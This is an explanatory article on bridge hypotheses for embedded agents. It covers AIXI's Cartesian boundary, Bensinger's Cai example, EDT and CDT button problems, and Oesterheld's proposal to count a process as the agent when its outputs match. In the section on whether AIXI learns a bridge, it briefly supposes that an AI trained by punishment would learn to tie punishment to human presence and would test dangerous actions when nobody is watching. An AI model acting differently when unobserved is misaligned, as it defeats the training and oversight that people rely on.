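# Oesterheld's behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges

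## The problem of an agent that is part of the world it models

A phenomenological bridge hypothesis, or bridge hypothesis, links what an agent observes and does to physical events in a model of the world. The theory of idealized artificial agents needs such hypotheses because a complete physical description of a universe doesn't identify the agent within it. For example, the description might be a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change state by fixed local rules) and its starting state. This gives the state of every cell at every moment but doesn't label any of them "you". To act on the description, an agent must still work out which processes in it are the agent's own seeing, computing and choosing.

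Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction and Marcus Hutter's theory of action are mathematical ideals that leave the agent out of the world it reasons about. This led to the problem of deciding which physical processes in the world are instances of the agent. In October 2017 Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory, proposed deciding by behavior, so that a physical process counts as an instance of the agent if the agent believes that the process's outputs match its own.

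### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff's 1964 setting separates the agent from its environment. Each turn, the environment emits one bit, and the agent must predict the next one. Soares (2015) describes the rules in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Any computer program that prints bits counts as a possible environment. The score for a prediction is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came. A program n bits long has weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

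Solomonoff induction is the ideal way to play. The agent starts with every program at its weight. When a bit arrives, the agent throws out all programs that printed something else. Its probability that the next bit is 1 is then the share of the surviving weight held by programs about to print 1. Suppose only two programs survive, one of 10 bits that prints 1 next and one of 13 bits that prints 0. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so the agent expects a 1 with probability 8/9. In reality, infinitely many programs survive, and no computer can carry out the procedure. It is still a strong standard, because Solomonoff proved in 1978 that its predictions converge to the true probabilities for any computable source.

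Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, adds actions. A program now receives the agent's actions as input and returns a percept each turn, made up of an observation o and a numerical reward r. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write AIXI's action at step k, with planning up to step m, as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

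The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal computer, q is a program and ℓ(q) is its length. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that output exactly the percepts o₁r₁…oₘrₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ, which excludes any program that contradicts the past. The bracket multiplies this total weight by the reward still to come. The remaining operators work backwards from step m, averaging over possible percepts and selecting the best action at each step.

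This notation already assumes a Cartesian boundary, meaning that the agent stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels. Actions enter q as arguments, with no account of what produces them, and percepts are defined as whatever q returns. The agent itself is the long calculation to the left of the last sum. No q can contain that calculation, because it is uncomputable and every q is an ordinary program. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and does not suppose that the game is simulating him.

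Making AIXI computable does not remove the boundary between agent and environment. Soares imagines an inductor that considers only programs shorter than some length, running for at most t steps per turn. Running them all takes the inductor more than t steps per turn, so any program that simulates a universe containing the inductor also needs more than t. The inductor therefore assigns probability zero to its own existence.

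He also describes a game in which the boundary puts the agent at a disadvantage. A box gives one prize for an easy action and ten for a hard one, which requires the agent to reverse a hash (recover a scrambled input, which takes a lot of computation). The box also contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot. In Hutter's setup, the environment receives only the chosen action, but the physical box also responds to the heat the agent produces while choosing it, which can differ between two machines that output the same action.

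### Bridge hypotheses and the example of Cai

In a series of posts on the forum LessWrong in 2013 and 2014, Rob Bensinger, writing with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, posed the open problem of replacing Cartesian reasoners with ones that can treat their own computations as physical processes in the world. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) calls this project naturalized induction. Bensinger attributes the difficulty to a mismatch of types. World models describe tiles, atoms, or fields, while an agent's data come in an internal format, such as colors. Something has to connect the two before an observation can count for or against a world model.

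His example is an imaginary agent named Cai, which sees colors in groups of four:

- cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta
- cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow
- cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta
- cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow

Cai sees colors in groups of four and must predict the next group. It believes it is the black center tile of a three-by-three cellular automaton, in which tiles can be white, black or gray and only tiles that share an edge affect each other. It conjectures that the four colors in each group come from its southern, western, northern and eastern neighbors, in that order. At least two hypotheses then fit everything it has seen.

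| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge from tiles to colors | Black gives cyan, white gives yellow, gray gives magenta | The same, except that a gray tile to the north gives cyan |
| Laws of the grid | Neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white and a gray one turns black; a black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile | Neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades |

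The two hypotheses differ on the third group, whose northern color is cyan. Under hypothesis A, the northern tile was black, and the laws of the grid need extra clauses to explain how black tiles appear and disappear. Under hypothesis B, the tile was gray and the oddity comes from Cai's senses. Hypothesis A has a simpler bridge but more complex physics than B, and the two make different predictions about what Cai will see later.

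Cai therefore needs to weigh the complexity of its world model against the complexity of its bridge rules. Bensinger points out that if complex bridge rules carried no penalty, Cai could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule tying each atom to some complex experience. If the rules had to be as simple as possible, it would conclude that the world is made of objects shaped exactly like its own mental states. Programmers could avoid this trade-off by fixing one bridge rule in advance, but that would build in a certainty about physics and the agent's future hardware that they do not have.

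The bridges in the table link neighboring tiles to sensations, but Cai also needs bridges for its reasoning and decisions. A single black tile is far too simple to do Cai's reasoning, so if Cai is in the grid, it must be a much finer pattern, and it has to form hypotheses about which one. A bridge hypothesis can also link a decision to the physical event that constitutes it, or to the movement that follows.

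### Whether AIXI learns a bridge by itself

Readers objected from the start that AIXI needs no such addition. Suppose the universe passes through states S(t), and AIXI's percepts are bits stored in one machine somewhere in it. A program that predicts those percepts by simulating physics must contain, besides the code for S, a routine f that finds the machine in the simulated state and reads off the bits. The program then prints f(S(t)). The routine f serves as a bridge hypothesis, and AIXI penalizes its complexity appropriately because its code adds to the program's length. Hypothesis B would need a few more bits in f for the northern exception but would save more than that in S, and AIXI would weigh the two against each other without having bridge hypotheses built in.

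The objection is good, and what it says about perception seems correct as far as it goes. Yudkowsky himself accepted the description.

The objection therefore holds for perception. He also accepted that the description stops working once something destroys the machine, because f then has no input. AIXI must fall back on some other program whose predictions nobody can foresee.

In Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), an invented defender of AIXI, Xia, strengthens the objection. She suggests pointing a scanner at AIXI's own transistors and feeding the readings into its input. She argues that the shortest program will soon include an excellent model of AIXI's hardware, and that a realistic view of its own body was all that anyone wanted.

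Bensinger replies that AIXI would know this hardware only as one more object in the environment. In the formula, future actions always come from the same maximization applied to an intact memory. A program q can predict that a magnet will flip a memory cell and that the scanner will report the flip, but no q can express that AIXI will choose differently afterwards. Nor can any q express that a faster processor would lead to better choices. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that because the actions enter the model from outside, the circuits that actually compute them look idle, and AIXI might remove them to save power.

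Xia's fallback is to train AIXI by punishing it a little whenever it nears a cliff or lifts an anvil over its own head. But AIXI would learn that punishment comes when a human hand is close to the button, and would have reason to test the cliff when nobody is there.

Bensinger's argument about death is weaker. He holds that AIXI can hardly come to expect its experience to end, because a program that reproduces the past and then halts is longer than one that reproduces it and continues. A commenter under *The Problem with AIXI* replies that some programs stop producing output without a halting instruction, by looping forever, and that such a program can sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis. The commenter also reports Hutter's view that the anvil problem will not matter in practice, because an agent will form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera.

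A patch discussed on LessWrong builds on that idea. The agent recomputes what it would have chosen at each past step and compares this with what the camera shows its body doing. During harmless tampering with its hardware, the two differ in ways that physics predicts, so the agent can infer that an anvil dropped on its hardware would permanently disrupt its actions. If the patch works, an agent could learn to avoid damage without representing its choices as products of its hardware. It is unclear whether it would also understand upgrades to its hardware.

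Bensinger did not have a finished alternative either. When Xia asked whether combining simple universes with simple bridges would give better predictions, Bensinger granted that the worry was reasonable and that nobody had done the math.

### AIXI with its own actions in the hypotheses

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct fix for this problem, which people had usually assumed, without proof, would fail. Their "joint AIXI" applies Solomonoff's weighting to the whole history of actions and percepts, so each hypothesis must predict what the agent does as well as what it sees.

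Their negative result shows that adding the agent's actions to the hypotheses can interfere with learning even in a trivial environment, one that returns each action as the next percept. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that the joint mixture gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero, whereas AIXI's ordinary mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive number.

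In the proof, an adversary picks the actions, and its sequence has to be uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter choose this worst case because AIXI's actions come from a process harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so little else can be assumed about them. Joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence, so whether it behaves well in reasonable environments is open. The agent does learn every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes, if the probabilities for the next symbol are rescaled to add up to 1. Without rescaling, Solomonoff's weights can leave them adding up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Whether the result also holds for environments that involve chance is open, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does.

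They regard another variant, reflective AIXI, as the neater solution. It relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device, and that answers at random where a definite answer would produce a contradiction. With it, the agent and its environments are at the same level of computability, and AIXI can have hypotheses about itself. The agent still needs unlimited computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) extends the approach to many agents. Each agent holds beliefs over "universes" that contain it, predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and can learn from its own behavior how similar agents will behave.

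These constructions remove part of the Cartesian boundary, since the hypotheses must now explain the agent's behavior. But the history in joint AIXI is still given as a string already divided into actions and percepts, and self-prediction in the later framework uses the same two kinds of symbol. Cai, by contrast, had to find the actions and percepts in a grid of tiles.

### Embedded agency and two decision rules

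Demski and Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, treat this as part of the wider problem of understanding agents that are smaller than their environment and made of the same material. They divide that problem into four overlapping parts. Decision theory covers how such an agent can compare actions when its choice is itself a fact about the environment. Embedded world-models is about how the agent can model a world too large for it to represent in full. Robust delegation concerns trusting successors, including the agent's own future self, and subsystem alignment concerns keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole.

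Naturalized induction falls under embedded world-models, as does anthropic reasoning (how to reason about the number of copies of oneself that exist). Demski and Garrabrant credit Oesterheld with describing the obstacle as a mismatch between "mental stuff" and "physics stuff". They mention Bensinger's bridge as one possible structure but are not sure it is the right one. It is certainly not how they imagine babies learning, and each of its hypotheses describes the world as if from no position inside it.

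Soares had run into the same obstacle while trying to define naturalized induction as precisely as Solomonoff's problem. One should presumably test an algorithm only on universes that contain it, but nobody could say what it means for a universe to "embed" an algorithm. Later formal work addresses this question directly, most notably infra-Bayesian physicalism, Vanessa Kosoy's 2021 theory of naturalized induction.

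The question matters in decision theory because an agent has to know what follows from its choice, and "follows from" means different things in the two standard theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions the agent's beliefs on each action and recommends the one with the best expected result, which is the action the agent would be gladdest to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best causal effects and ignores anything the action is evidence for but does not cause.

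EDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a clear box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the expected value under EDT is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so EDT recommends taking one. CDT recommends taking both, because the contents of the opaque box are already fixed and taking both yields $1,000 more either way.

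## Why decisions depend on what counts as the agent

Newcomb's problem specifies that the agent is the one standing in front of the boxes, but an agent whose hypotheses are cellular automata isn't told where it is in them. In *Naturalized induction*, a LessWrong post that preceded his behavioral proposal, Oesterheld (2017) argued that such an agent cannot use EDT or CDT to make decisions until it has a bridge hypothesis.

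### Expected utility over world models

For an agent that weighs complete world models, EDT recommends the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{m \in M} P(m \mid a, o)\, U(m)$$

Here A is the set of available actions, M is the set of world models, and o is everything the agent has observed, which may include facts about itself. U(m) is the value of world m. A world model covers the whole history of a universe, so U(m) already includes the value of the action's consequences. The weight P(m | a, o) is the probability of world m, given that the agent has observed o and takes action a.

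CDT differs only in the weights, which are P(m | do(a), o). Here do(a) means that an outside intervention sets the action to a, so the action is not evidence about its causes. Both theories condition on the observation o.

Bayes' theorem shows where the agent's place in the world comes in:

$$P(m \mid a, o) = \frac{P(m)\,P(o, a \mid m)}{\sum_{m'} P(m')\,P(o, a \mid m')}$$

P(m) is the prior probability that m is the real world, based for example on m's simplicity. P(o, a | m) is the probability that the agent observes o and does a if m is the real world. If m is a cellular automaton, we can calculate P(o, a | m) only after deciding which pattern of cells is the agent and which changes in that pattern count as observing o or doing a.

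Formal treatments often stipulate the probability that links an agent's action to the state of its environment. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) distinguish the theories by the probability each uses for a hidden state s of the environment. EDT uses P(s | a), and CDT uses P(s). They give their agent a model that includes P(a | s), the chance that it takes each action in each hidden state. In their version of Newcomb's problem, for instance, the agent takes one box with probability 1 − ε if the opaque box is full, where ε is a small error. They acknowledge that neither kind of agent models itself as part of the environment.

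Oesterheld illustrates the general rule with five world models, each with a prior probability of 1/5. Worlds 1 and 2 contain no agents, and world 3 contains no agent that observes o. Worlds 4 and 5 each contain exactly one agent that observes o. Observing o therefore rules out worlds 1 to 3 and leaves worlds 4 and 5 with a probability of (1/5)/(2/5) = 1/2 each.

Now suppose the agent in world 4 takes action a₁ and the agent in world 5 takes action a₂. Taking a₁ is then conclusive evidence that world 4 is the real one, though the action does not change which world is real. If world 4 is worth 10 and world 5 is worth 3, EDT values a₁ at 10 and a₂ at 3, so it recommends a₁.

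The example is easy because it stipulates who the agents are and what they observe. Suppose instead that world 3 contains a process that observes o under one interpretation of its states but not under another. With the same prior and observation, three worlds remain possible with probability 1/3 each if the process counts as the agent, and two with probability 1/2 each if it doesn't.

### Two agents in one world

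Oesterheld's first decision problem, One Button Per Agent, puts two similar agents with the same goals in separate rooms, each with a button. Pressing agent 1's button produces 1 unit of utility, and pressing agent 2's produces −50. You know that agent 1 is an instance of you, but agent 2 may or may not be one.

If agent 2 is not an instance of you, you are agent 1. Pressing causes a gain of 1 and has no effect on the other room, so CDT recommends pressing. If agent 2 is also an instance of you, you cannot tell which room you are in. If each room has probability 1/2, the expected value of pressing is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−50) = −24.5, so CDT recommends not pressing. More generally, if your probability of being agent 2 is c, the expected value is 1 − 51c, which is negative once c exceeds 1/51, or only about 2 percent.

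EDT recommends against pressing in both cases if the agents' choices are sufficiently correlated. If they always choose alike, the total is −49 if you press and 0 if you refrain, whether agent 2 is you or someone very like you. If agent 2 is a separate agent and your pressing raises the probability that it presses by d, pressing is worth 1 − 50d. EDT therefore recommends against pressing whenever d is above 2 percentage points, so even a weak correlation is enough.

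The problem is essentially Newcomb's problem for an agent that might be in a simulation. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent, and the simulated agent also seems to face two boxes. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 if you are the real agent, but costs the real agent $1,000,000 if you are the simulated one, because the predictor then leaves the opaque box empty. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if each case has probability 1/2, CDT favors taking one box by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. If the simulation doesn't count as you, CDT favors taking both.

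In causal decision theory (CDT), it matters whether a predictor simulates you or predicts you without a simulation, if only a simulation could be you. As Oesterheld explains, an agent using CDT can control what a process does only if the agent believes it might be that process. One commenter under *Naturalized induction* recalled Stuart Armstrong's point that the predictor's method shouldn't matter.

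### One agent in each of two worlds

So far, EDT's recommendations have not depended on whether agent 2 is an instance of you, but in One Button Per World they do. There are two possible worlds, only one of which is real, and each contains a single agent in a room with a button. Pressing the button produces 1 unit of utility in world 1 and −50 in world 2. The agents are similar and share the same goals, and you know that the one in world 1 is an instance of you. Oesterheld gives no prior probabilities, so we will assume 1/2 for each world. We will also assume that the agents would choose alike, so that pressing is not evidence for either world.

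If both agents count as you, your observations fit both worlds and pressing is worth −24.5. If only the agent in world 1 counts, nobody in world 2 could be you making your observations, so you rule that world out, just as the agent in the earlier example ruled out worlds 1 to 3. Pressing is then worth 1. EDT and CDT agree in both cases.

One reader asked whether world 2 might still exist if the agent is not in it. Oesterheld replied that it would not, because the two worlds are rival hypotheses about what is real. If the agent is in world 1, there is no other room in which a similar agent could do harm.

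The table shows the value of pressing compared with not pressing, assuming that the agents make the same choice and that you give equal probability to each position you might occupy.

| Problem and theory | Second agent counts as you | Second agent does not count as you |
|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent, CDT | −24.5 | +1 |
| One Button Per Agent, EDT | −49 | −49 |
| One Button Per World, CDT | −24.5 | +1 |
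| One Button Per World, EDT | −24.5 | +1 |

In One Button Per Agent, agent 2 is present whether or not you call her an instance, and your choice is evidence about hers. In One Button Per World, your observation can reduce the probability of world 2 to zero before you consider any action. Conditioning on an action cannot then raise that probability, however strongly the two agents' choices are correlated.

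You might instead give the bridge hypothesis a probability. If b is your prior probability that the agent in world 2 is an instance of you, world 2 has a probability of b/(1 + b) after your observation. Pressing is then worth (1 − 50b)/(1 + b), which is negative when b exceeds 2 percent. This calculation assumes that the statement "that agent is an instance of you" can be true or false.

The result for One Button Per World conflicts with a remark in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023). In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), Garrabrant distinguished between an agent that regards itself as a physical object performing one act and an agent that regards itself as an algorithm choosing its output wherever it runs. MacDermott and colleagues write that this distinction "appears irrelevant to evidentialists",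 because evidence about what you decide here and now is also evidence about what agents like you decide in similar situations, and vice versa.

The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates how decisions can depend on what counts as the agent. You and an opponent with identical source code each choose whether to cooperate or defect. On a physical view of causation, changing your policy does not change your twin's, so CDT defects. On a logical view, changing what your source code does changes both policies, so functional decision theory (FDT), which chooses the output of a decision algorithm for all of its instances, cooperates. EDT cooperates on either view because your choice is evidence about your twin's.

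The same reasoning applies to One Button Per Agent. In the exchange, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked how closely other agents must resemble you before you should reason as if you controlled their choices, and gave voting as an example. Demski first pointed to how strongly your decision correlates with theirs. This answer is workable for voters, who all live in the same world.

It fails in One Button Per World because EDT conditions on the agent's observations as well as its decision, and the remark by MacDermott and colleagues is only about the decision. EDT needs a bridge for the observations, since the agent must know which worlds contain someone who has made those observations and might be the agent. If you count every process that runs your algorithm as yourself, and the agent in world 2 runs it, you keep world 2, but if you count only a particular physical object in world 1,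 you drop world 2. Updateless EDT, which picks the policy that was best before the observation, avoids this difficulty only if its earlier beliefs still included world 2.

### How many instances there are

The same probabilities also depend on anthropics, the separate question of how to weigh worlds that contain different numbers of observers. Suppose world 5 in the earlier example contained two agents observing o instead of one. People who agree on which processes are agents can still disagree about whether that makes world 5 more probable than world 4.

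Cooper and colleagues give an example in which everyone can agree on the instances. A predictor fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent takes one box and 0.25 if it takes both. The predictor can produce these odds by flipping a coin. On heads, it fills the box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent takes one box. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails.

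"Halfing" keeps the probability of tails at 1/2, because the agent was going to face the boxes either way. It splits that 1/2 evenly between the real and simulated agents, so the agent has a 1/4 probability of being the simulation. "Thirding" gives the three possible positions equal probability, so the agent has a 1/3 probability of being the simulation.

With the usual prizes, CDT favors one box by $249,250 under halfing and by about $332,667 under thirding. If the simulation does not count as the agent, CDT favors taking both by $1,000. The bridge therefore determines the recommendation here, and the choice between halfing and thirding affects only the margin. If the clear box held $400,000, that choice would also change the recommendation, since CDT would favor both boxes by $50,000 under halfing and one box by about $66,667 under thirding.

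### Whether a process really runs an algorithm

Oesterheld concluded that agents need a good answer to the bridge problem, but he doubted that one exists. He suspected that a statement such as "this physical process implements this algorithm" cannot be objectively true or false, because there seems to be no way to test it. Two people could agree about every cell in a cellular automaton but disagree about whether one pattern of cells runs a given program. They would make the same predictions about every later cell, so no observation could settle their disagreement.

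He did think some cases were uncontroversial, such as a world containing only rocks, which has no agents. He considered matching processes to programs by their outputs, but objected that programs with the same outputs can work very differently inside. He then turned to approaches that don't need a bridge.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If its meaning is reversed there, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill holds that there are just two physical processes, and no fact about which algorithm they run until someone interprets their inputs and outputs.

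Oesterheld exempted logical decision theories, the family to which FDT belongs, from the problem of naturalized induction. MacAskill's argument suggests that FDT faces a version of it anyway, since it must distinguish processes that run the agent's algorithm from those that merely correlate with it. Under FDT, you should take one box if the predictor's symbols are interpreted as running your algorithm, and both boxes if they are not. The argument has less force against evidential theories because they use every correlation, whether or not the process runs the agent's algorithm.

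A commenter on *Naturalized induction* argued that if there is no objective fact about whether an algorithm exists in the world, there is also none about which agents exist, and so no decision theory is objectively correct. Oesterheld agreed that the bridge problem seems to imply some relativism about decision theory, but he compared decision theories to priors, axioms and goals. A probability is correct relative to a prior, a theorem relative to axioms and an action relative to goals, and any attempt to justify these starting points must eventually stop.

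The commenter replied that a starting point can be true because it matches reality, even if nobody can prove it. The examples were the principle that a statement cannot be both true and false in the same way, and the rule that three possibilities each have a probability of 1/3 when nothing favors any of them. The commenter also proposed continued existence as an objective goal, arguing that everything tends to exist.

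The distinction between truth and proof answers the regress well, but some examples support it better than others. The rule about three possibilities requires an agreed way to divide them up, and an agent without a bridge hypothesis cannot tell which possibilities contain it. An agent's tendency to exist does not show that it ought to want to exist. The realist reply also does not resolve Oesterheld's original doubt, because a bridge hypothesis can match reality only if there is a fact for it to match.

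The commenter's first inference also does not follow. Even if it is a matter of choice whether agent 2 counts as you, EDT and CDT still disagree about One Button Per Agent when she does not count as you, and one of them could be objectively right about that case. In One Button Per World, however, neither theory can recommend anything until the agent settles on a bridge.

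## Counting a process as the agent when its outputs match

In *Naturalized induction*, Oesterheld rejected matching processes to programs by their outputs, though he thought it went in the right direction. Near the end, he wondered whether an agent should keep ordinary EDT and count anything that could be it as itself.

He returned to the behavioral idea on his own blog on 22 October 2017, this time as a proposal. Johannes Treutlein (2017) linked to *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges* on the Alignment Forum on 20 November. Oesterheld had credited Treutlein with helping to form most of his views on the topic. The link post received no comments.

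### The criterion and One Button Per World

Let A be the agent's present decision, treated as a computation that needs no further input because the agent has already made its observations. Let B be some process in a world model. B is an instance of A if the agent is certain that the two outputs are the same, whatever they turn out to be:

$$P(A = B) = 1$$

The earlier post similarly suggests that if implementing a program is a yes-or-no matter, one could require perfect correlation. Requiring equal outputs is slightly stricter, since a process that always does the opposite of the agent is also perfectly correlated with it.

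The criterion partly addresses Oesterheld's doubt that there is any fact about which program a process runs. An agent can have evidence about whether two outputs match, such as a proof that two programs always agree or a long record of their agreement.

In One Button Per World, where pressing is worth 1 in world 1 and −50 in world 2, the two agents never exist together, so you have to compare what each would output in her own world. If you are certain that they would make the same choice, the agent in world 2 is an instance of you, so world 2 remains possible and you should not press.

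If you think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that she would choose differently, she no longer meets the criterion. You then rule out world 2, so pressing is worth 1 and the recommendation reverses. The same doubt has a much smaller effect under EDT in One Button Per Agent, where both agents exist. If each action is equally likely, it changes the value of pressing from −49 to −48.9.

### Different steps, same output

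Oesterheld's main objection in the earlier post was about sorting programs. Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts each half the same way and merges the results. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Given the same input, both return the same list, but Oesterheld wrote that they have very different "subjective experiences" (the quotation marks are Oesterheld's).

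The objection is good if the bridge is supposed to identify experiences, but much weaker if it is supposed to guide a choice. Suppose two robots each decide which of two doors to open by sorting the same list of prices, one with merge sort and the other with insertion sort. If you are the first robot and learn that you will open the left door, you can infer that the second will open its left door too, even though the two algorithms compare the prices in different orders.

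The inner process can still affect a decision in other ways. For a shuffled list of a thousand items, merge sort makes roughly 10,000 comparisons and insertion sort about 250,000, so the robot using insertion sort takes longer and gives off more heat. In Soares's game with the thermometer, that heat could destroy the prizes. But a world model already includes heat as part of the physical history, so the agent can account for the heat's effects without treating the hotter robot as a different agent.

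Inner structure is also evidence about behavior that nobody has seen yet. One participant in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* hoped to learn more from human behavior combined with brain structure and scans than from behavior alone. The participant conceded that behavior alone might be equivalent to the combination for a superintelligence that could analyze every counterfactual universe, but not for real AIs. The criterion allows for this, because an agent can use what it knows about a process's inner structure to predict its output.

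An agent with selfish goals is a harder case. If it wants to avoid only its own pain, it must know which experiences are its own before it can assign values to worlds, and it can't learn that from matching outputs. It can use the criterion to identify whose choices go with its own, which is enough when its goals don't refer to itself, as in the button problems.

### When the agent makes the comparison

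Suppose we replace agent 2 in One Button Per Agent with a machine whose button is jammed down, so that it always outputs "press". If you are already certain that you will press, you are also certain that your output matches the machine's, so the criterion counts the machine as you.

This leads a CDT agent into a cycle. If it might be the machine, it calculates that pressing is worth −24.5 and decides to refrain. Its output then no longer matches the machine's, so it is not the machine, and pressing is worth 1 again.

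The agent can avoid mistaking a jammed machine that always presses for itself by judging whether their outputs match before it knows what it will do. If it gives itself a 60 percent chance of pressing, its probability of matching the machine is also 60 percent. It can still be certain of matching a true copy, because it can know that two runs of the same program agree without knowing the result.

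The criterion works only if the agent has limited knowledge of logic. The output of a deterministic program is a mathematical fact, so an agent that knew all such facts would already know its own choice. Any device that always outputs that choice would then count as an instance of the agent. The criterion should therefore use the beliefs of an agent that has worked out which programs give the same output, but not what that output is. It's not obvious how to specify that stage of reasoning in general.

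Another remedy is to compare the outputs for every possible input. This excludes the jammed machine, which would press even when the agent would refrain, and still counts merge sort and insertion sort as matching. But a predictor in Newcomb's problem might simulate the agent only in front of the two boxes, with no program for any other situation. The agent should consider that it might be that simulation, yet a requirement to match on all inputs would exclude it.

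### How much agreement is enough

A strict reading requires a physical process to match the agent's outputs with certainty. Even an exact copy of the agent's program runs on hardware that can fail, so under this reading the agent may have no instances, perhaps not even its own body. The obvious response is to require only a high probability of agreement, such as 0.85.

Suppose processes A and B agree with probability 0.9, and so do B and C. A and C can differ only if at least one of those pairs differs, so they agree with probability at least 0.8, and exactly 0.8 if the two disagreements never happen together. In that case, with a threshold of 0.85, B is an instance of A and C is an instance of B, but C is not an instance of A. "Being the same agent" is then not an equivalence relation, so it doesn't sort processes into separate groups. At a threshold of 1 the problem disappears, because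 A and C must agree if both always agree with B.

A and B count each other as themselves, but A discards worlds that contain only C, while B keeps them. This may lead them to choose differently, which would lower the agreement that made them count as one agent.

There is a worse problem with using the probability of agreement. Oesterheld noted in *Naturalized induction* that a single number can't express the dependence between two random variables. With two actions, the joint distribution has four probabilities that sum to 1, so it takes three numbers to describe. In One Button Per Agent, EDT needs to know how much your pressing raises the probability that agent 2 presses. Two cases with nearly the same rate of agreement can give opposite answers:

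| | Two agents who usually press, independently | Two agents with strongly linked choices |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that each presses | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Probability that they agree | 0.905 | 0.9 |
| Rise in the probability that agent 2 presses if you press | 0 | 0.8 |
| Value of pressing under EDT | +1 | −39 |

The agents in the first column agree because both like pressing, and neither choice is evidence about the other. A threshold on agreement would treat them as one agent before it treated the linked pair as one. If the criterion comes in degrees, it should measure how far one output depends on the other. EDT already uses that quantity when both agents exist, so an EDT agent doesn't need the criterion in One Button Per Agent, but does need it in One Button Per World to decide which worlds its observations leave open.

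### Observations that lead to the same action

The criterion compares only outputs, but an agent also has to learn from what it sees. In a variant of One Button Per World, a lamp in the room is red in one world and green in the other. Before you see the lamp, the two worlds are equally likely. Pressing the button is worth 1 in the red world and −50 in the green one. If you see a red lamp, you should press.

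But suppose you are certain that you would act the same way whatever the lamp's color. The agent in the green world then has the same output as you. If matching outputs is enough to make her an instance of you, you cannot rule out being in the green world, even though you see a red lamp. Pressing is then worth −24.5, so you don't press. You would reason the same way if you saw green, so your belief that color makes no difference to your action is correct.

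An agent that expects color to make a difference acts differently. When it does not see green, it rules out the green world, since the agent there is not an instance of it, and presses. When it sees green, it refrains. Its expectation is also correct, and it gains 0.5 on average, while the other agent gains nothing. The criterion permits both ways of reasoning and gives no grounds for preferring the better one.

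The natural fix is to include the observation in the output, so that the agent outputs "red, press". The process in the green world would output "green, press" and fail to match. This works, but the agent must now find the color report in the physics as well as the action. Cai, the imaginary agent in the grid, would have to work out which tile states amount to seeing cyan. This is Bensinger's original problem, so matching actions can't replace a bridge for perception.

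### Reading an output off a physical history

Finding even an action in physics takes some work, though some artificial worlds make it easy. In Botworld, a simulated world of robots that run small programs, each robot has numbered registers, and *Exploring Botworld* specifies that register 2 holds the output. A cellular automaton has no such label, so to say that a pattern of cells outputs "press", the agent needs an interpretation, which is a function that takes a physical history and returns an output.

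Depending on the choice of function, an agent who always does the opposite of what you do can count as a copy of you. Suppose agent 2 behaves this way, and the function maps her physical pressing to "refrain" and her refraining to "press". Her output then always matches yours. In One Button Per Agent, CDT then gives pressing a value of 25.5, because you might be the agent whose "press" leaves the harmful button alone. The calculation is consistent, but counting her as an instance of you is odd.

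A much stranger interpretation could use a function that ignores a rock, runs your decision program and returns the result. Under this interpretation, the rock's output matches yours with certainty. You can know this before you know what you will choose, so judging the match early doesn't rule the interpretation out. Every world with a rock would then contain an instance of you, even though Oesterheld used a world containing only rocks as his example of a world that clearly contains no agents.

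Gary Drescher discusses such "joke interpretations" in his book *Good and Real* (2006), and philosophers had argued about similar cases for years. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system realizes every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves from state to state. A rock exposed to its surroundings never returns to exactly the same state, so one can label its state at each moment with whatever state the automaton should be in then. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar under some interpretation of its molecules.

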